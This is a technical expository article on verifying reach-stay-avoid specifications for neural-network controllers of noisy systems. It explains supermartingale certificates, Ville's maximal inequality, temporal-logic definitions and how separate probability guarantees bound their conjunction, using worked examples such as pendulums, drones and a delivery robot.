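# Reach-stay-avoid specifications for learned controllers under noise

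## A controlled system with noise, and the tools for bounding its behaviour

A reach-stay-avoid specification requires a controller to bring a system subject to random disturbances into a target region without touching any hazard on the way, and then to keep it there, each with a stated probability. For example, a drone may have to fly past buildings to a landing pad and then hover over the pad in gusty wind. The subject belongs partly to control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, and partly to formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its specification. It has become more pressing as engineers train neural networks to act as controllers, because they can learn almost nothing from a network's weights about how the controlled system will behave.

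Proofs in this field usually use a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the function meets certain conditions at each state, they imply a lower bound on a probability. The number is a little like energy. If it falls on average as the system runs, it seldom rises very far, so the system seldom reaches hazardous states if they all have high numbers. Making this precise requires a model of the system and a few facts about random processes.

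### The system and its policy

In discrete time, the model is an equation for the next state:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the current state (a list of numbers such as positions and velocities), u is the control action, and w is a random disturbance with the same distribution at every step, independent of everything before. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use this model in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. They assume that the states lie in a closed and bounded region and that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a fixed constant limits how much f can magnify a difference in its inputs.

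The equation determines probabilities only once a policy π sets the action, u = π(x), which makes the next state f(x, π(x), w). This depends only on the present state and a fresh disturbance, not on how the system reached x, so the closed loop is a Markov process. Each starting state then has a definite probability of hitting a hazard or of reaching the target, though there is hardly ever a formula for it. The Markov property requires a policy that depends only on the present state. If a controller averages its last ten sensor readings, those readings must become part of the state before the closed loop is Markov.

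Physical systems run in continuous time, where a stochastic differential equation takes the place of the update rule:

dX = f(X, u) dt + g(X, u) dW

The first term is the drift, the predictable part of the motion. The second is the diffusion, which scales the noise from a Wiener process W (Brownian motion). Over a short time h, the state moves by about f·h plus a random displacement with mean zero and standard deviation g·√h. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, argue that this model needs its own certificates because a discretised system only approximates the continuous one. In one of their examples, the continuous process decays at rate 0.5 and its obvious step-by-step counterpart at rate ln 2, about 0.69, so a proof about the discrete process does not by itself establish the result for the continuous one.

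### A pendulum, and why its policy needs a proof

Neustroev and colleagues' main test case is an inverted pendulum, a ball on a rod half a metre long. A motor with limited torque drives the rod, and noise disturbs its angular velocity. The policy is a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 units, which takes the angle and angular velocity and returns a torque. They trained it on the pendulum without noise.

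The state consists of two numbers, so the sets can be drawn in a plane with the angle on one axis and the angular velocity on the other. Angle zero is upright. The initial set, from which the guarantee must hold, is a rectangle around the hanging position, where the rod is within an eighth of a turn of pointing straight down and moves at no more than 1 radian per second. The target set contains the states in which the rod is at or above the horizontal and moves no faster than 4 radians per second. The unsafe set consists of two rectangles in opposite corners of the plane, where the rod has turned at least three quarters of the way round from upright and is still spinning in the same direction at 10 radians per second or more. The policy therefore has to swing the pendulum up and catch it without sending the rod whirling round.

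In the discrete-time pendulum task of Žikelić and colleagues, the controller instead has to balance the pendulum. The initial set is a square of half-width 0.3 around the upright position at rest, and the target is a square of half-width 0.2 inside it, so some runs begin in the target. The unsafe states again lie at two opposite edges of the state space.

A trained network can do well on such a task and still come without a guarantee, partly because of what training optimises. Žikelić and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise expected performance and leave out safety constraints. In their own pre-training step, the policy earns a point for each step in the target set and loses a point for each step in the unsafe set. In runs of 200 steps, a cautious policy that always reaches the target set after 60 steps scores 140. A faster policy reaches it after 40 steps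 in 95% of runs and scores 160, but in the other 5% it ends up in the unsafe set and scores −10. The faster policy averages 151.5, so training favours it despite those failures. Even algorithms designed for safety mostly still optimise expected reward and try only empirically to make safety likely, according to *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023).

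The other obstacle is that simulation covers only finitely many runs of finite length. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, notes that nobody can simulate every behaviour of a system with continuous states, and that simulation may miss the bad ones. Noise and long horizons make this worse. If a system fails with probability one in a million at each step, 1,000 runs of 200 steps will show no failure about 82% of the time. If the same system runs forever, it fails with probability 1. A requirement to stay in a region forever also covers the time after any simulation ends.

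### Lyapunov functions and the effect of noise

For over a century, control theory has had an alternative to simulation for systems without noise. A Lyapunov function V assigns a nonnegative number to each state and never increases along the motion, so V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every state x. Checking this inequality involves only one step from each state, but it constrains the system for all time. If the system starts in a sublevel set, the set of states where V is at most some level c, then V ≤ c after the first step, hence after the second, and so on. A set like this, which the system never leaves once it starts there, is called invariant.

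A one-dimensional example shows how noise can break invariance. Let x' = 0.85x and V(x) = |x|. Every step shrinks V by 15%, so the interval from −1 to 1, a sublevel set of V, is invariant. Now suppose that each step instead multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.2, each with probability one half. The average multiplier is still 0.85, but from x = 1 the system moves to 1.2 half of the time, so the interval is no longer invariant. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, says the basic difference between the two settings is that with noise, some paths may leave the sublevel set.

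If we required that V never increase under any possible disturbance, the toy system would fail, and so would most noisy systems. Prajna observes that worst-case analysis of a system with random disturbances usually concludes that the system is unsafe, however unlikely the unsafe runs are. It is more useful to ask how likely those runs are.

### Expected decrease

A weaker condition, expected decrease, makes this possible. It requires E[V(x')] ≤ V(x), where the average is over the disturbance. In the toy system the left side is 0.85·|x|, so the condition holds everywhere. Like the Lyapunov condition, it is local, meaning it involves only one state and one step at a time.

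As the system runs, V takes the values V(x₀), V(x₁), V(x₂) and so on. Because the closed loop is Markov, the expected next value given the whole history equals the expected next value given the present state, and expected decrease bounds it by the present value. The sequence is therefore a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. Kushner compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game, which can rise in a single round but is never expected to rise in the next one, whatever has happened so far.

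If V falls on average by at least some ε > 0 per step outside a region, the system must also reach that region. V starts at V(x) and cannot drop below zero, so the system takes at most V(x)/ε steps on average to get there. Kushner gives this figure as a bound on the mean return time.

Expected decrease seldom holds at every state. Where V takes its minimum, a disturbance can only raise it, so the condition fails if the noise does not vanish there. Certificates therefore require expected decrease on only part of the state space, and the proofs consider the system only until it leaves that part. The exit time is random, so the proofs must handle it with some care.

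### Hitting times and fresh starts

The first hitting time of a set is the first time the system is in the set, or infinity if it never is. It varies from run to run, but an observer can always tell whether it has come yet. A random time with this property is called a stopping time. The time from which the system stays in the target forever is not a stopping time, because an observer who sees the system in the target cannot know whether it will leave later.

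Stopping times matter here because we can freeze a process at one, letting it run as usual until then and holding its value constant afterwards. A frozen supermartingale is still a supermartingale, because a constant does not increase. If V decreases in expectation only in some region, freezing it when the system first leaves that region still yields a supermartingale. Neustroev and colleagues build theirs this way.

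Second, the system restarts at a stopping time. Under the Markov property, the process from any fixed step k onwards behaves like a new one started at the state xₖ. The strong Markov property extends this to stopping times. Suppose the pendulum first enters the target at some state y. The probability that it stays in the target from then on is the same as for a pendulum that starts at y, no matter how long the swing-up took or what path it followed. Olsson (2017), in *Stopping Times and the Strong Markov Property*, proves the result for discrete time by grouping the runs by the value of the stopping time. The ordinary Markov property applies at step k to the runs that stop there, and summing over all k gives the result. In continuous time, the stopping time has too many possible values for this sum. However, the regularity assumptions that Neustroev and colleagues place on drift and diffusion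 make their systems Feller–Dynkin processes, which have the strong Markov property.

### The maximal inequality

Nearly every certificate centres on the bound that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at a has probability at most a/b of ever reaching a level b > a. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) attributes the result to Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939.

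The proof takes a few lines, and Žikelić and colleagues and *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, give it in much the same form. Call the process M and let T be the first time at which M is at least b. Freeze M at T. The frozen process is a supermartingale, so its expected value at any step n is at most a. On the runs that have reached the level by step n, the frozen value is at least b. On all other runs it is at least zero. Its expected value is therefore at least b times the probability that T ≤ n, which gives

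b · P(T ≤ n) ≤ a

Divide by b and let n grow without limit.

For a process that starts at 1, the probability of ever reaching 10 is thus at most 0.1. A fair coin game attains this bound. A gambler starts with 1 coin, bets one coin per toss, and stops at 0 or 10 coins. The expected fortune stays at 1 and the game ends at 0 or 10, so the probability of ending at 10 is exactly 0.1. The bound therefore can't be improved without more information about the process. It also requires M to be nonnegative. A gambler with unlimited credit, whose fortune can fall arbitrarily far below zero, reaches 10 coins with probability 1. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that nonnegativity is what allows one to stop a supermartingale at any stopping time without further conditions.

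Markov's older inequality gives the same bound a/b, but only for a single moment fixed in advance, and summing it over infinitely many moments gives no useful bound. The maximal inequality covers all moments together with the same a/b, so it applies over an unlimited future. If V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 10 on the unsafe set, and V decreases in expectation wherever it is below 10, then the probability that the system ever enters the unsafe set is at most 0.1. Prajna used supermartingales in this way to bound the probability of reaching unsafe states.

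How tight the bound is depends on the choice of V. In the toy system, using |x| gives a probability of at most 0.1 that a run from 1 ever reaches 10. The square x² also decreases on average, to 0.845 times its current value at each step, and it must rise from 1 to 100 for the run to reach 10, so the bound drops to 0.01. The cube of |x| gives 0.001. The fourth power grows by about 7% per step on average, so it gives no bound. Kushner concludes from a similar example that the fastest-growing function that still satisfies the condition tends to give the best estimate, and that a good function is tailored to its system.

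### The same tools in continuous time

Continuous time has no next step over which to take the average. The generator replaces it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Lyapunov stochastic function*, defines it as a limit: take the expected change of V over a short time h, starting from x, divide by h, and let h go to zero. For a system on the line with drift f and diffusion g the result is

GV(x) = f(x)·V'(x) + ½·g(x)²·V''(x)

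where V' and V'' are the first and second derivatives of V. The first term is the ordinary rate of change along the drift, and without noise it is all there is. The second comes from the size of the random kicks. A kick has mean zero, but its square has mean g²·h, of the same order as the drift's contribution, so the curvature of V does not drop out in the limit. Expected decrease now reads GV ≤ 0. Where it holds, V along the path is a supermartingale up to the time of leaving the region. The maximal inequality carries over for processes with right-continuous paths, and *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* uses it in that form.

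The second term can determine whether the system is stable. Neustroev and colleagues give the example dX = aX dt + σX dW, in which the drift alone makes the state grow exponentially and the controller only adds noise in proportion to the state. If σ is greater than √(2a), the noise stabilises the system. With a = 0.4 and σ = 1, the generator applied to V(x) = xˢ for positive x gives s·(0.5s − 0.1)·xˢ, which is negative for s between 0 and 0.2 and zero at s = 0.2. Taking s = 0.2, the maximal inequality gives an upper bound of 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, on the probability that a path starting at 1 ever reaches 10, and this is also the exact probability. The system is stable in the sense that almost every path eventually tends to zero, but about 63% of paths grow tenfold first.

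## What it means to reach, stay and avoid at once

The maximal inequality bounds the probability of a single event, such as ever entering the unsafe set. A reach-stay-avoid specification combines several events, and authors combine them in different ways. The same run can succeed under one definition and fail under another that looks similar, so a probability means little unless we know which event it refers to.

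### A specification with two probabilities

Neustroev and colleagues build their specification from an initial set, a target set and an unsafe set for each time t, and two numbers ε and δ, each at least 0 and less than 1. The target and unsafe sets can change over time, so a hazard can move or grow. Each target set lies in the interior of the safe states, so a system in the target is never in the unsafe set. Here ε and δ are probabilities of success, not the small quantities these letters usually denote. Both are 0.9 in the paper's two experiments.

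Write Xₜ for the state at time t. A policy satisfies the specification if, for every initial state, there is a random time τ, finite with probability 1, such that P(E_RA) ≥ ε and P(E_S) ≥ δ for these two events:

- E_RA: X_τ is in the target set, and Xₜ is outside the unsafe set for all t < τ.
- E_S: Xₜ is in the target set for all t ≥ τ.

E_RA places no condition on the system after τ. Only E_S rules out the hazard from then on, because a system that remains in the target cannot touch the hazard. If both events occur, the system avoids the hazard forever, but if only E_RA occurs, it may reach the target safely, then drift out and enter the hazard.

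Both events must therefore use the same τ. Suppose the state is a position on a line, the target runs from 4 to 6, and positions of 9 and above are unsafe. The system starts at 0, moves to 4, then 7, then 9, and finally returns to 5 and remains there. If τ is the time of the visit to 4, E_RA occurs and E_S does not. If τ is the time of the return to 5, E_S occurs and E_RA does not. No choice of τ gives both, which is correct because the system entered the unsafe region. But if an engineer proves separately that the system reaches the target safely and that it eventually stays in the target, using a different time in each proof, both statements are true of this run, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the run was safe.

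### The requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, a formal language for properties of whole runs, makes these differences easier to see. Let R mean that the system is in the target and A that it is in the unsafe set. The symbols are:

- ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and".
- ◇ is "eventually": now or at some later time.
- □ is "always": now and at every later time.
- U is "until": φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some time and φ holds at every time before it.

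A formula is true or false of a single run. A probabilistic specification sets a minimum probability that a run satisfies the formula.

Avoiding the unsafe set A until the system reaches the target R is ¬A U R, and avoiding it forever is □¬A. Staying is ◇□R, which means that from some time on, the system is always in the target. By contrast, □◇R requires only that the system keep coming back, so it may leave infinitely often. The full requirement is ◇□R ∧ □¬A. The joint event "E_RA and E_S" corresponds to ¬A U □R, which is equivalent to the full requirement because the target and the unsafe set do not overlap. A stricter version replaces ◇□R with ¬R U □R, which requires the system to enter the target and never leave.

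The table applies the formulas to six runs on the same line, with the target from 4 to 6 and the hazard from 9 upwards. Each run continues the pattern of its last few numbers.

| Run | ¬A U R | □¬A | ◇□R | ◇□R ∧ □¬A | (¬R U □R) ∧ □¬A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5, 5, 5, … | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 4, 7, 5, 5, 5, … | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0, 4, 7, 4, 7, … | yes | yes | no | no | no |
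| 0, 4, 7, 9, 9, 9, … | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0, 4, 7, 9, 5, 5, 5, … | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 0, 9, 5, 5, 5, … | no | no | yes | no | no |

Five runs satisfy the formula ¬A U R, but two of them hit the hazard after leaving the target. The formula nevertheless expresses the usual meaning of "reach-avoid". *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) defines it as reaching the target before entering the unsafe set, with a single required probability p, and sets no condition on what follows. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, also apply the constraint only until arrival. That is enough when the task ends there, as when a drone lands and switches off its motors, but not when the drone has to hover.

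Whether a run satisfies ◇□R does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. Deleting the first thousand steps would not change the result, and no finite observation can settle it. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) develops a general method for specifications that are invariant to time shifts in this way. The avoidance condition □¬A is not invariant, because a single visit to the hazard violates it, and deleting the first two steps of the last run in the table would remove that run's only visit.

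### Reaching the goal without staying

A controller that optimises only for arrival may be unable to stay. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) illustrates this with a double integrator, a point mass on a line whose controller sets its acceleration between −1 and 1. The goal is position p = 1 at any velocity, and there is no hazard. The paper compares a controller that minimises the time of first arrival with one that minimises a stabilising objective. The first reaches the goal sooner but then orbits in the plane of position and velocity, passing through the goal repeatedly. The second takes longer to reach the goal but stays there.

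The mass reaches the goal whenever p = 1, but it can stay there only if v = 0. Suppose it starts at rest at p = 0. Under full acceleration it arrives at p = 1 after √2 ≈ 1.41 seconds, travelling at a speed of 1.41, and overshoots. The quickest way back is full acceleration towards p = 1, which makes it overshoot again, so the mass swings between 0 and 2 forever. To arrive at rest, it must accelerate for one second and then brake for one second, taking 2 seconds in all.

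So and Fan note that the two objectives give similar results when the goal contains only equilibrium points, where the system can rest. Such points are hard to find for a general nonlinear system and may not exist. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, also treat reaching and stabilising as separate problems, both under a worst-case disturbance. They solve the second in two steps, combining their reach-avoid strategy with a Lyapunov-type function.

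Stabilising differs slightly from staying. So and Fan require that the distance to the goal tend to zero and that the system avoid the unsafe set at every step. A system that halves its distance to the goal at each step meets the first condition without ever reaching the goal. If we enlarge the goal by any positive margin, a system that meets the first condition eventually enters the enlarged goal and stays there, because its distance to the original goal falls below the margin and remains there.

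### Three paths of a noisy system

With noise, the parts can come apart even between runs of the same controller. The appendix of Neustroev and colleagues returns to the system dX = aX dt + σX dW, with a = 0.4, where the policy only sets the noise level σ. The target is the interval from −1 to 1. The unsafe set at time t runs from 2 + 8e^(−0.075t) to 10. At first it contains only the point 10, by time 10 it extends down to about 5.8, and eventually it comes close to 2. The appendix shows one sample path for each of three policies:

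- With σ = 1.0, the path satisfies all parts of the specification at time 10.
- With σ = 0.92, the path converges to zero and so satisfies the stay part, but it fails the reach-avoid part.
- With σ = 0.84, the path satisfies the reach-avoid part but does not stay.

The stabilising threshold σ = √(2a), here about 0.894, comes from the way percentage changes compound. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. Over a short time h, the noise multiplies the state by roughly 1 + σ√h or 1 − σ√h, equally often. One kick of each kind multiplies it by 1 − σ²h over a time of 2h, so the noise shrinks a typical path at rate σ²/2 while the drift makes it grow at rate a. The exact solution confirms this:

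Xₜ = x₀ · exp((a − σ²/2)·t + σWₜ)

The Wiener process Wₜ has typical size √t, so the term proportional to t dominates over long times. The net rate a − σ²/2 is −0.1 for σ = 1.0, about −0.023 for σ = 0.92 and about +0.047 for σ = 0.84. The average over all paths, however, grows as e^(0.4t) for every σ. With σ = 1.0, the average at time 10 is about 55 times the starting value, while the median is 0.37 times the starting value. The average is so much higher because a small number of paths reach enormous values.

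None of the three plotted paths establishes a probability. Neustroev and colleagues themselves point out that each policy has paths that fail the specification, especially when they start near the unsafe set. For this system we can work out how common they are. The power xˢ again gives exact hitting probabilities, now with s = 1 − 2a/σ². For a path that starts at 5, the probability of reaching 10 before 1 is

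(5ˢ − 1) / (10ˢ − 1)

This is about 65% for σ = 1.0, 69% for σ = 0.92 and 73% for σ = 0.84. The point 10 is unsafe at all times, so at least that share of paths fails the reach-avoid part in each case. From that starting point, the policy whose plotted path fully succeeded would fail on most runs.

The stay part divides the policies much more sharply. With σ = 1.0 or 0.92, almost every path tends to zero, so if the process keeps running after any visit to the hazard, ◇□R has probability 1. With σ = 0.84, almost every path eventually exceeds every level, and the probability is 0. Yet the net rates for 0.92 and 0.84 differ by only 0.07 per unit of time, which noise can easily hide in a short plot.

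### Which arrival counts

Neustroev and colleagues' definition requires some suitable τ but does not specify how to choose it. For the policy with σ = 1.0, the probability of staying after τ can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on that choice.

Suppose first that τ is the time of first entry. A path coming from above enters the target at x = 1, where the noise is still active. Over very short times the noise outweighs the drift, so the path crosses 1 infinitely often in any interval that starts at its arrival, however short, and the probability that it stays in the target from first entry on is zero.

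If τ is instead the first time the path falls to 0.1, the path later climbs back to 1 with probability 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.63, so it stays with probability 0.37. For the path to stay with probability 0.9, τ must be the first time it falls to 0.00001. If τ is the time of the last entry, the path stays with probability 1, because almost every path has a last entry.

Neustroev and colleagues illustrate the definition with a path that enters the target, leaves, and then enters again and stays. They want to find the moment of the later entry, but it is not a stopping time, so the strong Markov property does not apply there. Their proof instead uses the time when the path reaches an inner set, which corresponds to 0.1 or 0.00001 in the example. This choice is conservative because a run that leaves the target after reaching the inner set counts as a failure, even if it later returns for good and never went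 near the hazard.

Meng and Liu (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Probabilistic Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications using Stochastic Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, choose the first entry. Their system is a stochastic differential equation with a bounded perturbation added to the drift to represent model errors. They write γ for the first time the state is in the target Γ, and σ (here a time rather than a noise level) for the first time it enters the unsafe set or leaves a large bounded workspace. A run succeeds if γ is finite, the state stays in Γ from time γ on, and σ is infinite. The system meets the specification if a run succeeds with probability at least p for every initial state and every admissible perturbation.

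Taken literally, this definition has the same defect as first entry in the example. If a path starts outside the target and enters through a smooth boundary that noise acts across, it leaves again immediately, so the probability of success is zero. The problem does not arise for paths that start inside the target or for systems whose noise vanishes at the boundary. It also need not arise in discrete time, because a single step can carry the state well past the boundary.

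Results in the same paper suggest that Meng and Liu meant a weaker event. They prove that if a system converges safely to a set with probability at least p, it satisfies the reach-avoid-stay specification for any slightly larger target. Their argument shows that the system is in the larger target at all times after some fixed T, which is a form of ◇□R and does not involve γ. A similar fixed time appears in an earlier definition for systems without random noise, in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020). That definition requires one time T after which every solution from the initial set is in the target, whatever the bounded perturbation, and it requires that no solution ever enters the unsafe set.

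Under noise, requiring all paths to settle in the target by a common deadline can slightly lower the probability of success. In the example with σ = 1.0, some paths are still outside the target at any fixed T, although almost all of them settle in it later. As T grows, the probability of being in the target at all times after T rises towards the probability of ◇□R, but it need not equal it at any finite T. Meng and Liu's proposition keeps exactly the same p for a finite T, but strictly speaking, the limit gives only a probability as close to p as one likes.

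### Staying forever or for a fixed time

Many definitions use a finite horizon. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) considers the initial states from which a system can reach the target before the unsafe set within a time T, with probability greater than p. It treats staying as a variant in which the state remains in a given set from time 0 to T. Hirsch and colleagues list five standard finite-horizon tasks, including being in a set at a final time and remaining within a constraint until a final time. None requires the system to reach a set at an unspecified time and then stay there.

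In timed versions of temporal logic, an interval attached to a symbol limits the period it covers. For example, ◇□[0,60]R is true if at some time the system begins a stretch of 60 seconds in the target. This is far weaker than ◇□R, which requires the system to eventually stay in the target forever. If a hovering drone has a probability of 0.001 of leaving its target in any given second, independently of the past, it stays for a minute with probability 94% and for an hour with probability 3%. The probability that it stays forever is zero. For a camera drone with a half-hour battery, the finite requirement makes more sense, provided the interval matches the length of the job.

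Some specifications combine time-limited stages with a final stage that has no natural end. In *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (2025), each target and each obstacle has its own time horizon. After the system reaches the last target, the controller must stabilise it at a chosen point while still avoiding any obstacles.

### One probability or two

Meng and Liu attach a single probability p to the whole event. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) does the same for omega-regular specifications, a class of properties of infinite runs that includes all of linear temporal logic. A single probability directly measures how likely the whole task is to succeed, but two give more information about the kind of failure to expect. For example, an operator may tolerate a drone drifting off the pad far more often than one crashing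 on the way.

When a specification gives two probabilities, it must be clear which runs the second one refers to. Imagine 1,000 runs, of which 900 arrive safely and 810 of those then stay, while the other 100 never settle in the target. The share that stay is 0.9 among safe arrivals but 0.81 among all runs. Neustroev and colleagues' condition P(E_S) ≥ δ refers to all runs, so this system would fail it for δ = 0.9. Their proof, however, bounds the probability of staying for a system that starts in the inner set, so the bound is known to apply only to runs that have arrived there. The proof therefore supports the conditional reading, in which a system that has arrived safely stays with probability at least δ.

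Under the unconditional reading, a run also counts towards P(E_S) if it passes through the hazard and then settles in the target, as the path with σ = 0.92 does, although nobody would call that a success. The two readings give different bounds on the probability that both events occur.

These distinctions disappear if every part has probability 1. Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, work with such a version for discrete-time linear systems. Their running example is a robot in two rooms with a sliding door between them. It has to go to whichever target the environment currently requests, avoiding the walls and, when the door is shut, the door as well. For each combination of request and door position, which they call a context K, a policy C must satisfy this formula with probability 1:

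□( □(C ∧ K) ⇒ ◇□R ∧ □¬A )

Here C means that the policy is active, K means that the context holds, and ⇒ means "implies". If, from some time on, the policy stays active and the context continues to hold, the robot must eventually stay in the target and must avoid the unsafe set throughout. Read literally, the formula requires neither if the context later changes. The paper's sufficient conditions are stricter because they keep the robot out of the unsafe set at every step and under every possible disturbance.

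Probability 1 is attainable here because Bahari Kordabad and colleagues assume that the disturbances are bounded and that some controller can keep the state in the target under every possible disturbance. In the system x' = x + u + w, with w between −1 and 1 and a target from −2 to 2, the action u = −x makes the next state equal to w, which is always in the target. If w were standard normal, the state would leave the target with probability of about 4.6% at each step under the same controller, and so would eventually leave with probability 1. Under their assumption, a robot that switches to the controller that holds it in the target on first entering never leaves, so it doesn't matter which entry τ refers to or whether the probability of staying is conditional on safe arrival.

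## What separate guarantees say about the conjunction

An engineer can prove separately that a system reaches its target, avoids the hazard and stays in the target. If the proofs concern the same policy, they imply a lower bound on the probability that the system does all three, though often a weak one. The bound improves when the stay proof starts from the states in which the system enters the target. Proofs about different policies may imply nothing about the joint requirement, even if each gives probability 1.

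### Three policies that each meet one requirement

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a yard and has to park in a bay on the far side of a flooded dip. At each step it can wait, rush or brake, with these results:

- In the yard, waiting and braking leave the robot where it is. Rushing takes it to the bay dry with probability 0.4 and into the water with probability 0.6.
- From the water, every action takes it on to the bay.
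- In the bay, braking holds the robot, while waiting and rushing let it roll back to the yard.

The bay is the target and the water is the hazard. A policy that always waits avoids the water with probability 1. A policy that always rushes reaches the bay with probability 1, in at most two steps. A policy that always brakes keeps the robot in the bay with probability 1 once it is there. From the yard, however, each of these policies has probability 0 of meeting all three requirements together.

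The best policy, even allowing memory and random choices, rushes in the yard and brakes in the bay, and it succeeds with probability 0.4. A successful run must rush at least once to leave the yard, and the first rush ends in the water with probability 0.6 whatever the robot did before. If we lower the chance of a dry crossing from 0.4 to 0.01, all three separate proofs still hold, but the highest probability of success falls to 0.01. Guarantees for different policies therefore imply no positive lower bound on what a single policy can achieve.

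Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, give a more realistic case. A ship travels along a river in random wind. It has to reach a port without hitting an island or leaving the channel, and it can anchor for good in a patch of shallow water. For each required probability of staying safe, they compute the policy that is most likely to reach the port:

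| Required safety | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Hits the island or leaves the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

The ship can stay safe with probability 0.95 and can reach the port with probability 0.669, but a ship that meets the higher safety requirement reaches the port only about one time in twelve. These figures describe a grid model of the river. Omidi and colleagues estimated its transition probabilities from 100 random draws for each state and action.

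*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) studies such trade-offs in general for systems with finitely many states. In its smallest example, a controller chooses once among three actions. The first reaches state P₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches state P₂. The second reaches P₂ with probability 0.8 and never reaches P₁. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. By choosing at random, the controller can obtain any weighted average of these pairs of probabilities. For example, tossing a fair coin between the first and third actions gives 0.55 for P₁ and 0.25 for P₂.

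Their algorithm decides whether some policy achieves a given list of probabilities, in time polynomial in the size of the model, but it treats each probability separately. If each run ends at whichever of the two states it reaches first, the third action reaches each state with probability 0.5, yet no run reaches both. To check the conjunction, the engineer has to enter it as a separate property.

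### One policy with separate probabilities

Suppose now that all the proofs concern the same policy, and that its runs satisfy n properties with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A run violates the conjunction only if it violates at least one property. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). On the other hand, the conjunction cannot be more likely than its least likely part. Together these facts give

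max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If three properties each hold with probability 0.9, the probability that all three hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, inclusive. On the same line as before, with a target from 4 to 6 and a hazard from 9 upwards, suppose the system must reach the target within three steps, avoid the hazard forever, and eventually stay in the target. The last two columns of the table show how often each run occurs under two policies.

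| Run | Arrives in time | Avoids the hazard | Eventually stays | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5, 5, 5, … | yes | yes | yes | 70% | 90% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, … | no | yes | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0, 9, 5, 5, 5, … | yes | no | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0, 4, 7, 4, 7, … | yes | yes | no | 10% | 0% |
| 0, 9, 9, 9, … | no | no | no | 0% | 10% |

Under both policies, the reach, stay and avoid properties each hold with probability 0.9. Policy A's failures occur in different runs, so all three properties hold together in only 70% of runs. Policy B's failures occur in the same runs, so all three hold together in 90%. A controller that picks A or B at random before each run can achieve any success rate between 70% and 90%, depending on the the probability of picking each.

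Without the deadline in this example, a run that eventually stays in the target has also reached it, so the reach guarantee adds nothing. The avoid and stay guarantees, at 0.9 each, then give a joint probability of at least 0.8. Such logical relations are worth looking for before using the general bound.

If the failures are independent, the probability of meeting all three requirements is the product of the three probabilities, 0.729. Failures are seldom independent, because one gust can make a drone both late and unsafe. The true value can also be lower than the product, as it is under Policy A.

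Certified lower bounds on the separate probabilities give only a lower bound on the joint probability, because the true probabilities may be higher than the certified ones. Three certified bounds of 0.9 guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.7, but they do not rule out one above 0.9.

For three separate proofs to guarantee a joint probability of 0.9, their failure probabilities must add up to at most 0.1. If the three properties share this equally, each must hold with probability of about 0.967. An uneven split such as 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 also works, and may be easier to achieve if one property is much harder to prove than the others. With an equal split, the maximal inequality requires each certificate to rise to thirty times its starting value before a failure can occur, compared with ten times for a single property proved at 0.9.

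One way to avoid this drawback is to prove several parts as a single event. Žikelić and colleagues do this with the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), a certificate whose one failure probability covers both reaching and avoiding. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, also treat reach-avoid as one event with one required probability. They criticise learning methods that turn the goal into a reward and safety into a limit on accumulated cost, because these substitutes generally do not preserve the structure of the original problem.

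### Guarantees in sequence

The requirement to stay usually begins after arrival, and using this order gives a better bound. Let B, the arrival set, be a set of states inside the target. Suppose one proof shows that, with probability at least a, the system enters B without first touching the hazard. A second proof shows that, from every state in B, the system has probability at least b of remaining in the target forever.

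Since τ is a stopping time, the strong Markov property applies. Of the runs that arrive safely at a state y in B, the share that stays is therefore the stay probability from y, which is at least b. Averaging over all the arrival states gives

P(arrive safely and stay) ≥ P(arrive safely) · (lowest stay probability over B) ≥ a · b

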